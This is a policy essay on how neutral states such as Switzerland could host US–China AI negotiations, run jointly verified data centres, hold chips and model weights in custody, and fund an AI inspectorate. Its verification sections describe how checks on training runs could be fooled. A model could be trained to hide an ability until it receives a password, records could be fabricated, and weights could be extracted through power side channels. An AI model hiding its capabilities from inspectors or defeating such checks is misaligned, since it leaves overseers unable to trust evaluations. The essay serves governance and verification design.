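American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had authorised the talks at their meeting in Woodside, California, the previous November. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American controls on chip exports. American officials had said before the talks that these controls were not up for negotiation and that they did not expect a joint statement.

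The Americans disagree about the reasons for the Chinese position. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials found the talk of losing control of AI rather abstract because their companies were concentrating on applications. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the officials were as indifferent to the most advanced systems, or as unaware of the risks, as they claimed. The talks were also badly timed, six months before an American presidential election. A different city probably would not have solved any of this. The two governments agreed that November to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, while their leaders were in Lima for an Asia-Pacific summit that both would have attended anyway.

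The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to many more participants but could not impose limits on anyone. The General Assembly created it as a forum for discussion. A week beforehand, Komaitis wrote in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) that nobody should expect consensus, since "that was never its purpose". He proposed judging the meeting by whether governments stayed willing to talk to each other, and warned that if delegates avoided security, the most important conversations would happen elsewhere. The Swiss environment minister Albert Rösti, representing the host, told delegates that AI governance must put people at the centre and asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

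The next meeting is the summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. It will be the fifth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and will include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will help to shape the programme and recruit participants. The Swiss Federal Council wants the summit to produce "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", and has ruled that sponsors may not influence the agenda or the political outcome. Nothing in the published plans would let the summit adopt a binding rule, so a government could attend and agree with everything said without taking on a new obligation, as with the other two meetings.

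The summit also has no permanent host. In January 2026 the Swiss government offered to host the 2027 summit but left the final decision to the Delhi summit in February, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed Geneva as the venue, calling it "the epicentre of multilateralism". The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Each host has to rebuild much of the organisation, which is tolerable for an annual conference but would not work for a body that tracks chips every day.

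### How much the venue matters

One argument for negotiating in a neutral country is that both delegations have the same status, as guests. A government that travels to its rival's capital may look to its own public as if it is asking for favors, and the host controls the building, the timetable and often the cameras. Komaitis gives the example of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who first met in Geneva in 1985, at a dangerous stage of the Cold War. They settled few of their immediate disputes, but in his view they showed that rivals can start talking before they trust each other.

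ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) found that the people it consulted broadly agreed on Switzerland's comparative advantage. This is weaker evidence for Geneva, because ICT4Peace and its partner, GenAI Zürich, are both Swiss and say their consultation was not a representative survey.

Recent trade talks between the United States and China are a better test. In May 2025 the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% in return. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in Geneva and agreed to suspend most of those duties for ninety days. Later that year the trade negotiators met in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur.

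As relations improved, the meetings moved to the two countries. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video. ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026) reported that the board's working group on farming met in Beijing.

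China and the United States also negotiated on AI without a neutral host. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism; the 2024 Geneva talks were a separate process. ABC Color places that round in New York and Washington. The September agreement on AI came two months after the UN's dialogue in Geneva, and the officials in charge were the same two who handle tariffs.

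The next exchange was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House account reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether or where it took place. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of advancing the dialogue there, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the leaders met on 19 November, and a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. A report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th and described preparations both online and in person, but named no city.

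The choice of venue seems to depend on relations between the two sides. They met in a third country when they were barely speaking, and their leaders visited each other once both wanted results. The third country didn't have to be neutral. Britain, Sweden and Spain are all members of NATO, and the United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the first AI summit, which Britain hosted. Meeting in Geneva helped in May 2025 but made no visible difference in May 2024, probably because both sides urgently wanted to stop a trade war in 2025, while neither had much to gain from an agreement on AI the year before.

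Cold War negotiators used both kinds of venue. From 1969 to 1972, American and Soviet delegations worked on their first strategic arms agreements in Helsinki and Vienna, the capitals of two neutral states, while Henry Kissinger negotiated some of the hardest points with the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements in Moscow. The technical drafting took two and a half years, and a quiet, neutral place suited both sides. An AI agreement would need similarly long and tedious work on matters such as how to count chips and what a report on a training run must contain.

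A good venue cannot keep negotiations going if one side wants to leave. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of talks in Geneva on intermediate-range missiles because American missiles had begun to arrive in Europe. The Standing Consultative Commission kept meeting in the same city because it had a treaty in force to oversee and a routine that both governments still valued. The two consultative bodies in Vienna lost important members when the United States left the Open Skies treaty in 2020 and Russia left it in 2021 and the conventional forces treaty in 2023.

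A state can also lose its appeal as a host if a party doubts its neutrality. In 2022 the United States and Russia planned to hold the next session of the commission for New START, their last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, in Cairo rather than Geneva. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow no longer considered Switzerland neutral enough after it adopted sanctions over Ukraine. Russia called off the Cairo session just before it was due to start.

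The case for neutral ground is stronger for a permanent headquarters than for a summit. Washington and Beijing can take turns hosting summits, but a technical body with seven divisions cannot move its staff and archives across the Pacific every few months. If it were based in either capital, the other side's inspectors would live under their rival's surveillance and depend on it for visas. The 2025 draft also needs nearly every country to join, including many with poor relations with one of the two powers. Most of them already keep diplomats in Geneva.

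A treaty body's headquarters need not be in a state outside the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is based in The Hague, although the Netherlands is a party to the chemical weapons treaty and a member of NATO. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the organisation's wireless network from a car parked next door, and expelled them. Russia remained a party to the treaty and kept sending diplomats to the headquarters. A neutral state bidding to host an AI secretariat would have to compete with treaty members like the Netherlands, which accept the same rules as the other parties and can let inspectors look at their own facilities.

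## Hosting technical facilities and holding sensitive items

Besides offices for a secretariat, an agreement on frontier AI would need computers for some of its checks. For example, an American company might declare a training run, and Chinese inspectors might want to confirm that the declaration is true. The surest way is to examine the training code, the data and the model weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets. The inspectors would also have to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knew them in advance could train its model to pass. The two sides therefore need a computer that can process both sets of secrets and release only a verdict.

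### The mutually verified data centre

One detailed plan comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. They propose a data centre that the rivals build, maintain and guard together, under the control of a third state or an international institution. Its main purpose is to run checks, in roughly this order:

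1. While the company trains its model at home, hardware in its data centre produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It does not disclose the file, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The Chinese side receives the commitments as the hardware generates them.
2. Later, the company sends its actual code, data and training records to the neutral site in encrypted form. Computers there compare them with the commitments, which shows whether these are the files the company really used.
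3. The Chinese side loads its tests, also encrypted, and the computers run them on the company's files.
4. Both governments receive the results.
5. The site deletes the files in a way that both can confirm.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips (including the H100) that hides data from a machine's operator and certifies which code is running. They could also come from network equipment that records the traffic between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such equipment, a "Secure Gateway Device" that taps a cluster's traffic so that the cluster's operator can show that no undeclared work took place.

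Each side would need its own evidence that the neutral site does only what they agreed. Before the site opened, inspectors from both sides would compare the building with its plans, identify every machine and trace the connections. Cameras and other sensors would then monitor for tampering. Both sides would read the code before it ran, and each could run checks on any part that the other kept hidden. Either the site would have no outside connection, or a gateway would use both governments' keys to encrypt all outgoing data, so that neither could read it alone. Harack and colleagues leave open how anyone outside a completely isolated site could know that its sensors still work if the sensors are cut off as well.

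Neither the United States nor China would want this building on the other's soil, because the host decides which people and equipment get in, can listen for stray signals and can, in the last resort, send in soldiers. China would worry about stolen tests and doctored results at an American site, and the American company would worry about the security of its weights at a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues conclude that a neutral host might be "one of the best overall options". They use "neutral" more loosely than the law does, to mean a state that is not strongly aligned with either side, so India might qualify as easily as Switzerland.

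Other researchers give the idea some support but little detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions new construction in a neutral country as one possibility. It calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the things governments would have to start developing early. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes small "trusted clusters" that could be on the inspected company's premises or elsewhere.

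The main alternative to a neutral host is inspecting the model at the company's own site. The weights then stay in the company's country, but the inspectors have to leave their own machines and tests in a rival's country. A neutral site is worth the trouble if the inspectors' secrets are nearly as sensitive as the company's, or if neither side will accept a result computed on the other's territory.

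### Repeating part of a training run

The parties might ask a host to rerun samples of a declared training run, to test a finished model, or to keep chips or weights in custody. Rerunning samples takes by far the most computing power.

During training, a company saves snapshots of the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors can pick an interval at random, load the snapshot from its start, run the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. Suppose the declared run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the inspectors repeat 1% of it on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

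- Work to repeat: 0.01 × 5 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP
- Speed of the site: 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second
- Time: 5 × 10^24 ÷ 4 × 10^18 = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's peak in a 16-bit number format. The chip is twice as fast in FP8, but the inspectors couldn't switch to that format to save time, because the rounding errors would differ and the snapshots would no longer match.

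At 2025 prices, the 10,000 chips alone would cost about $310 million, and the site would have nearly as many as Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. The sample is also five times the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so the site would need an exemption. Rerunning the pieces would not produce a new model, but anyone who diverted the chips to training could pass the limit in under three days. The exemption would therefore have to cover only checking, and the site would have to be monitored at least as closely as any other large cluster. The parties running the site would need the exemption even though the host is outside the treaty, because the limit would still bind them.

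A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under that draft, so a site of this size makes more sense under a looser treaty that audits large runs, or for checking what companies did before an agreement began. The host needs a smaller building if the limit is stricter. Under the draft, 100 chips could repeat 1% of the largest permitted run in about three days.

Sampling 1% of the record is usually enough to catch widespread falsification. If inspectors repeat 100 intervals out of 10,000, and 3% of the intervals are false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If only ten intervals are false, the chance falls to about 10%. Baker and colleagues also warn that a company might be able to fabricate records that pass a partial rerun, and that detecting them would take further tests. Even a successful rerun shows only that the declared work is genuine. The company could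 still have done an undeclared run on other chips, so inspectors would also have to account for how it used the rest of its hardware.

The choice of chip is also a problem. To repeat a run directly, the site needs the same kind of chip the company used, but the inspectors may suspect that the company's government has tampered with it. They could ask the company to convert its code for chips they trust, or they could imitate the suspect chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitation multiplies the cost by around 10,000, which would make it practical only for very small samples.

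### Testing a model without revealing it

Testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one. A few dozen or a few hundred chips would probably be enough. The model and the tests both go in encrypted, and the scores come out.

The inspectors would first want to confirm that they have the right model. A company could submit a weaker one, so Scher and Thiergart would require proof that the code and weights under test are the same as those in training or in use. Tests of the right model might still miss an ability, because a developer can train a model to hide it until it receives a password. A neutral site also can't improve the tests, which AI capabilities were still outpacing in 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work.

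Harack and colleagues' method also can't fully cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because secrets could enter or leave through those tools. The site could test what a model knows more easily than what it does with a web browser.

If an automated test gave an ambiguous result, the parties might want a person to examine the material. Unlike a computer, whose memory can be wiped, that person would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor see only agreed parts of the material and report a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from well outside the building. Afterwards the assessor might accept a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for some years. In the extreme version, the assessor would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases. A neutral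 state could supply assessors as well as a building, if it could find people willing to accept such restrictions.

### Custody of chips and weights

Custody means holding an item for others and releasing it only under agreed conditions. Chips suit it fairly well because inspectors can count them. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could gradually move some of their computing to neutral territory, each matching the other's steps. A government that later abandoned the agreement would lose the use of whatever it had moved, so moving it would make the government's promise more believable.

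Model weights are poorly suited to custody because an owner who hands over a copy can keep another. A host could store the copies that the technical body in the 2025 draft may demand. But if the parties wanted to lock a dangerous model away, the host could not prove that no other copies existed, however well it guarded its own.

Three arrangements from other fields show what the terms of custody can look like:

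| Case | Who held title | Who had access | What triggered release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian heavy water in Oman, 2016 | Iran, until it found a buyer | Oman stored it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the amount on arrival | A sale |
| Nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, stocked in 2019 | The IAEA | A Kazakh plant stores and guards the fuel under IAEA control | A decision by the agency's head to supply a member state that cannot buy fuel elsewhere and meets the conditions |
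| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, agreed in 2017 | Estonia | Estonia, with Luxembourg's officials needing its consent to enter | Estonia's own decision |

Oman is the closest to a true outsider, since it took no part in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. The deal capped Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, at 130 tonnes and required Iran to offer any surplus for export. In December 2016 the IAEA confirmed that 11 tonnes had reached Oman, where they could wait for a buyer. Critics objected that the water still belonged to Iran and should count towards its limit. An AI agreement would likewise have to settle in advance whether chips in a neutral warehouse count towards their owner's total.

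The arrangement also depended on the United States, even after it left the deal. In May 2019, a year after withdrawing, the United States announced that it would no longer permit this storage, and it could enforce that with sanctions. Oman couldn't guarantee that the United States would let anyone use the tanks it offered.

Kazakhstan is only a partial parallel because it is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its arrangement has the clearest terms of the three. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their normal supply for reasons beyond their control. The IAEA set the conditions of release in advance and applies them itself, so no government has to ask Kazakhstan for the uranium. The agency also needed a transit agreement with Russia, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and shipments have to cross a neighbouring country.

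The basic tool of nuclear custody is counting the stock, which can reveal a theft because the stolen uranium is missing. Counting would not reveal that someone had copied a set of model weights, because the original would still be there.

After cyberattacks in 2007 exposed how much Estonia depended on its digital services, it chose Luxembourg to host its land, population and business registers and its state gazette. They are in a high-security data centre in Betzdorf, with legal protection modelled on an embassy's, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* reported that Switzerland is also offering itself as a host, with its neutrality as one of its selling points. A Swiss state secretary described the idea as a "Vienna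 Convention for digital embassies", according to the same report.

These arrangements show that a state can give another government's computers protected status on its territory. But an AI site would have two depositors that expect each other to cheat, whereas Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to NATO and the European Union, and Estonia alone decides what happens to the data.

### Theft by a third state and seizure by the host

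A site that handled both powers' secrets would be among the world's most attractive targets for any other intelligence service. Harack and colleagues write that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre today could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, and that reaching that level of security would take years of intense work. Attackers might not need to break into the network, because someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from the model it is running, even with confidential computing switched on.

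Isolation, shielding and quick deletion all reduce the risk. Deletion probably helps most, since a site that holds one model for a fortnight exposes less than an archive does. This is a reason to keep checking and long-term custody as separate services, in separate buildings.

An attacker might also want to destroy the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises this problem for the clusters that American companies plan to build in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which could place important strategic assets in a volatile region. A politically neutral host within range of an attacker's missiles has the same problem.

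Seizure by the host is hard to rule out. A host agreement can forbid the police to enter, but Harack and colleagues insist that every scheme must assume the host could take the site by force. They would let each party wipe or destroy the computers' memory on its own authority. This works for checking, because the owner still has the originals at home. It would be disastrous for a deposit meant to survive a dispute, because a party that wanted to end the agreement could destroy the other side's property as well as its own. A custody site would need a different rule, perhaps one that let each party erase only its own keys.

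Wiping the memory also leaves the host with 10,000 working chips. The parties could require chips that stop working without regular permission from abroad, although Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust. Spreading the work over several countries would limit what any one host could seize. It would also keep a host from extracting concessions by threatening to shut the site, which is one reason Harack and colleagues think hosting would give a state little power. That seems right for a small checking site, but less so for a large store of chips that the depositors could not quickly replace.

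### Crypto AG

Secretly altered equipment may be the hardest failure to guard against, and Crypto AG is the best-known example. Boris Hagelin founded the company in Switzerland in 1952. In 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought it in equal shares and hid the purchase through a law firm in Liechtenstein.

Crypto AG then sold secure machines to a few countries, including Switzerland, and sold other countries machines modified so that the CIA and the BND could break the codes, according to Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*. The modified machines still encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so customers could use them every day without noticing anything wrong. The two agencies first called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon. The United States was reading the Egyptian delegation's messages home while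 mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, according to the Washington Post, which broke the story in 2020 with German and Swiss broadcasters.

Some customers grew suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for several months. The BND allegedly paid a $1 million ransom for his release. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reported that Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German writer on intelligence, said this was one reason the BND left the operation a year later. The CIA continued alone, allegedly until at least 2018.

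The Swiss side of the affair matters most for a future host. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew about the ownership from 1993, used that knowledge to read foreign messages itself, and did not inform the responsible minister. According to a Swiss government paper on the case, the defence minister first heard an outline in August 2019 and told her cabinet colleagues that November, when journalists were already preparing to publish. The parliamentary inquiry (Swiss Parliament, 2020) criticised the intelligence service for playing the matter down and the defence ministry for failing to see that it called for political action. Swissinfo reported that the inquiry also found the cabinet had remained uninformed partly because of its own poor supervision.

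For most of those years, a Swiss minister could have assured a foreign delegation in good faith that Swiss cipher machines were secure. A government's honesty offers little protection if it doesn't know what its own companies and intelligence service are doing. Parties to an AI agreement would therefore be unwise to accept a neutral state's certificate for the equipment in a shared data centre, even if they trusted the officials who signed it.

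### Guards, inspections and split keys

Crypto AG's customers bought sealed products from a single supplier, whereas the rivals in a shared data centre could insist on overseeing how the equipment is made and on taking some of it apart. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of security devices that would govern AI chips, suggests that two hostile blocs each build a version of the same security processor. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could also trust the result if it was confident that the blocs were not working together.

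They would also have inspectors closely examine a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors check a fraction p of the devices, and n of them are altered, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of finding an altered one if there are 1,000. In a building with only 10,000 chips, it would mean checking ten, with about a 10% chance of finding an altered one if there are 100. To raise that chance to 95%, inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips. If the examination ruins them, the loss would be some $9 million at 2025 prices, which is affordable. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and a sample of that size would not reliably find just one.

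Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on chips that both sides trust. *If you can't trust then verify* describes Naci Cankaya's idea of using an optical splitter to copy the signal in a fibre-optic cable, so that each side could analyse its copy on its own hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which fast, untrusted chips do the heavy computation, while small, simple devices compare the results and control what information gets out. Each side needs to trust only its own simple devices. The analysis still takes place in isolated rooms, so the parties would have to agree on where to put them.

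Joint guarding would make it harder to get anything out of those rooms. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the inspecting side supplies and operates the machines in an inner room. The inspected side controls the outer room, where its guards block radio signals and search people for storage devices as they leave. If the United States and China were checking each other, they would probably need two such suites, with the roles reversed in the second. The host's own police would guard the perimeter and have no reason to go further in.

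Split keys address both theft and seizure. The host stores an encrypted file, and the key exists only in pieces that other people hold. In one standard method, secret sharing, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key, but any two holders can combine their points to find the line and recover it. More complicated curves can require three or more holders.

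The host's power also depends on which shares are needed to open the file. If it takes only an American and a Chinese share, the host just stores the file. If it also takes a share held by the host, the host has a veto, and anyone who wants to block release can put pressure on it. If any two of the three shares are enough, one missing or stubborn party cannot block release, but the host can join with either country to open the other's model over its objection. A government that wants to stay on good terms with both would do well to refuse a share.

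## Paying for an agreement from outside it

Money is much easier to supply than a guarded data centre. A state can send it from anywhere, and if relations go bad, nobody has to get a warehouse full of chips off its territory. A state outside an agreement can pay towards it in four ways:

- A fixed share of what the meetings cost, as a condition of attending them.
- A voluntary gift to a common fund, which the treaty body spends as it sees fit.
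- A gift tied to a purpose, such as plane tickets for delegates from poor countries.
- Free premises or staff. Austria, for example, charges the UN bodies in the Vienna International Centre a token rent of one schilling a year, or about seven euro cents.

### A share of the meeting costs

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Centre for International Law, 2017), which bans nuclear weapons for its members, provides the clearest legal model in article 9. States that attend the treaty's meetings as observers share the cost with the parties, using the UN scale of assessment "adjusted appropriately". The scale sets the percentage of the UN budget that each member pays, based mainly on the size of its economy, and the percentages are recalculated so that the states at the meeting cover the whole bill. Observers owe nothing else. The parties alone pay for circulating declarations,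 and a state that gives up nuclear weapons should pay for its own disarmament and for the checks on it.

Switzerland pays toward the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without being a party to it. It helped negotiate the treaty, but in 2018 and 2019 its government decided not to sign for the time being and to attend as an observer, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*. The United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists it among 31 observer states at the New York meeting that March, alongside 55 parties.

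The sums are small. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2025) charge observers in the same way. The Mine Ban Convention's *Estimated costs for the Twenty-Fourth Meeting of the States Parties* (2025) puts its 2027 meeting at $603,200. Suppose an AI conference costs that much, and a neutral state with a UN rate of 1% attends. If most large economies come, the rates of everyone present might add up to 80%, and the neutral state would owe 1/80 of the bill, or $7,540. If the great powers stay away and the rates add up to only 20%, it would owe 1/20, or $30,160.

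A larger observer could have a problem in that smaller group, because a state with a UN rate of 5% would owe a quarter of the bill. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty capped any one state's share at 22% for their 2025 meeting.

In practice the clause works as an admission fee, since a government that doesn't want to pay can choose not to attend. If the parties to an AI agreement wanted an enforceable debt, they should ask each observer to accept the charge in writing when it registers, which would satisfy article 35 of the Vienna Convention.

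Most international bodies charge observers nothing, as the International Seabed Authority (2020) found when it considered introducing a fee. Among the exceptions, the UN charges the Holy See half of what it would owe as a member, while observers at the World Trade Organization (WTO) pay 0.015% of the budget, the same as its smallest members. The United States would have owed the Seabed Authority $731,444 for 2020 under the UN's formula, or $665 under a minimum fee like the WTO's. If an AI inspectorate had a budget of $100 million, a state that would owe 1% of it as a member would pay $500,000 as an observer under the first formula and $15,000 under the second. The Seabed Authority's finance committee worried that a fee would keep observers away, but its secretariat had too little data to say whether that happens.

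Cost-sharing works if governments pay on time. Just before the mine treaty's meeting in December 2025, the organisers had 98% of the $642,600 they needed, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Financial status of assessed contributions pursuant to Article 14* (2025). Other treaties have had more trouble. In 2008 a committee of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty asked for regular financial reports and agreed that members must pay their dues "in proper time", as the United Nations later recalled. In 2017 the UN cancelled the August session of its expert group on autonomous weapons because several governments had not paid their shares, and the group didn't meet until November.

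### What outsiders have paid for

Outside payers have spent far more on carrying out agreements than on meetings, but most of them were not neutral. The United States has never joined the mine treaty, but since 1993 it has spent more than $5 billion on clearing mines and destroying other abandoned or surplus weapons worldwide. In 2023 it gave about $310 million, nearly 40% of what donor governments spent on mine action that year. This funding didn't bind it to the treaty's ban, and in November 2024 it approved a shipment of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

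Japan and South Korea helped pay for an agreement that neither had signed. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. The reactors were expected to cost about $4.6 billion, of which South Korea agreed to pay 70% and Japan about $1 billion. Neither was neutral, since both are American allies and South Korea has never made a formal peace with the North. The project ended in 2006 with neither reactor finished, after the builders had spent roughly $1.5 billion.

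The Multinational Force and Observers, which monitors the Egyptian–Israeli peace treaty in the Sinai, is a closer parallel to an AI inspectorate because its staff check limits on troops and weapons. Egypt, Israel and the United States each pay about a third of its budget. The United States, which witnessed the treaty but is not a party to it, has recently paid around $25 million to $30 million a year. Other donors, including Japan, Germany and neutral Switzerland, have added much smaller sums.

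Switzerland was also a large donor to the UN for decades before it joined in 2002. By about 2000 it was paying the UN system roughly CHF 500 million a year, and its government expected full membership to add only about CHF 70 million. Much of the money went to specialised agencies that Switzerland had already joined, so it paid them as a member even though it was not a party to the UN Charter. It had accepted the Statute of the International Court of Justice in 1948 and shared the court's costs. Other payments were voluntary, including money for UN peacekeepers in Cyprus. In 1989 it also lent a medical unit to the UN mission in Namibia.

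Only one of these four cases, the Swiss payments to the UN, involved a neutral state giving on a large scale, and that money went to bodies that served nearly every country. In none of the four did a neutral state pay a large part of the cost of an arms agreement between two rivals. South Korea and Japan did pay a large part of the cost of such an agreement, but they did so because North Korea's weapons threatened them directly. A neutral state might see AI in the same way, since an accident with a very capable system elsewhere would harm it too.

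### A budget for 100 AI inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, which is a reasonable size to assume for an AI inspectorate in its first years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of chemical and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The salary bill is then:

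- At inspectors' pay: 100 × $80,000 to $130,000 = $8 million to $13 million a year
- At AI companies' pay: 100 × $500,000 to $3 million = $50 million to $300 million a year

In an inspectorate of 100 people, probably only some would need the skills to run a frontier laboratory. Counting chips and checking seals is closer to ordinary nuclear inspection, but reading training code for signs of cheating takes someone who has written such code. If 80 were inspectors paid $130,000 and 20 were engineers paid at AI companies' rates, their pay would total about $20 million to $70 million a year.

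Salaries are only part of the cost. The OPCW spends roughly €80 million a year in total, including on laboratories, travel and administration. One rich country could still afford these amounts. Switzerland's CHF 269 million package for international Geneva is worth about $330 million, enough to cover the most expensive version of the payroll for 13 months or the cheapest for about 40 years.

A neutral state might want to fund only the gap between what the inspectorate pays its engineers and what AI companies would pay them, so that the inspectorate can compete for staff. The money would have to go into the inspectorate's common payroll, not directly to the engineers. UN staff rules forbid employees to accept pay from any government, and an AI body would need the same rule. Otherwise, a company accused by an inspector whose salary was supplemented by Switzerland could question that inspector's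 independence.

High pay wouldn't solve every staffing problem. The OPCW limits most careers to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that it already loses experienced people as a result. AI inspectors would also know companies' secrets, so the parties might bar them from the industry for a time after they leave. A neutral state could make such a ban easier for inspectors to accept by funding university posts for them afterward.

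### Influence, dependence and withdrawal

Donors usually want some say over how a body spends their money. The nuclear ban treaty, for example, has a small travel fund for delegates from poor countries. The treaty's own members get priority, and donors can earmark part of their gifts for delegates from particular regions. If the fund can't cover every eligible party, the president-designate of the meeting consults the donor countries. This influence seems harmless in a travel fund, but the same rules in an inspectorate would let donors help decide which region gets fewer inspections.

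Outside funders had much more influence over the Korean project. South Korea insisted on its own reactor design. Japan suspended its support in August 1998 after North Korea fired a missile over Japanese territory, and resumed it in October. The missile had nothing to do with the reactors, and the framework included no North Korean promise about missiles, so Japan had in effect added a condition to an agreement it had never signed.

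Free staff can cause the same trouble. By the mid-1990s governments had lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers, mostly from rich countries that could afford to keep paying them. Poorer members objected that this gave the lenders too much influence at headquarters. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out the arrangement, and by early 1999 nearly all of these officers had gone. The department lost skilled people and had to replace them from its own budget.

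Caps on any one state's share of the budget have a weaker record. In 2002, the United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget and wanted to remove the director-general, José Bustani. It threatened to withhold its dues, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year, but he had already been replaced. A 22% share can therefore be enough to remove the head of an inspectorate, at least when the payer is a superpower. A neutral state with the same share would have less power to intimidate other members, but withholding its dues would leave the same gap in the budget.

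A funder can do the most harm by withdrawing suddenly. In November 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the consortium that ran the Korean project stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the international inspectors in December and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stopping the oil was not the only cause, since the accusation had already put the framework in doubt, but it gave North Korea a ready justification. In January 2025 the US State Department ordered the mine-clearance groups it funded to stop work during a review of foreign aid, and some resumed later. The mine treaty survived because its legal duties don't depend on American money. An AI agreement would be more fragile, because inspectors who go unpaid for two months may go to work for the companies they were inspecting.

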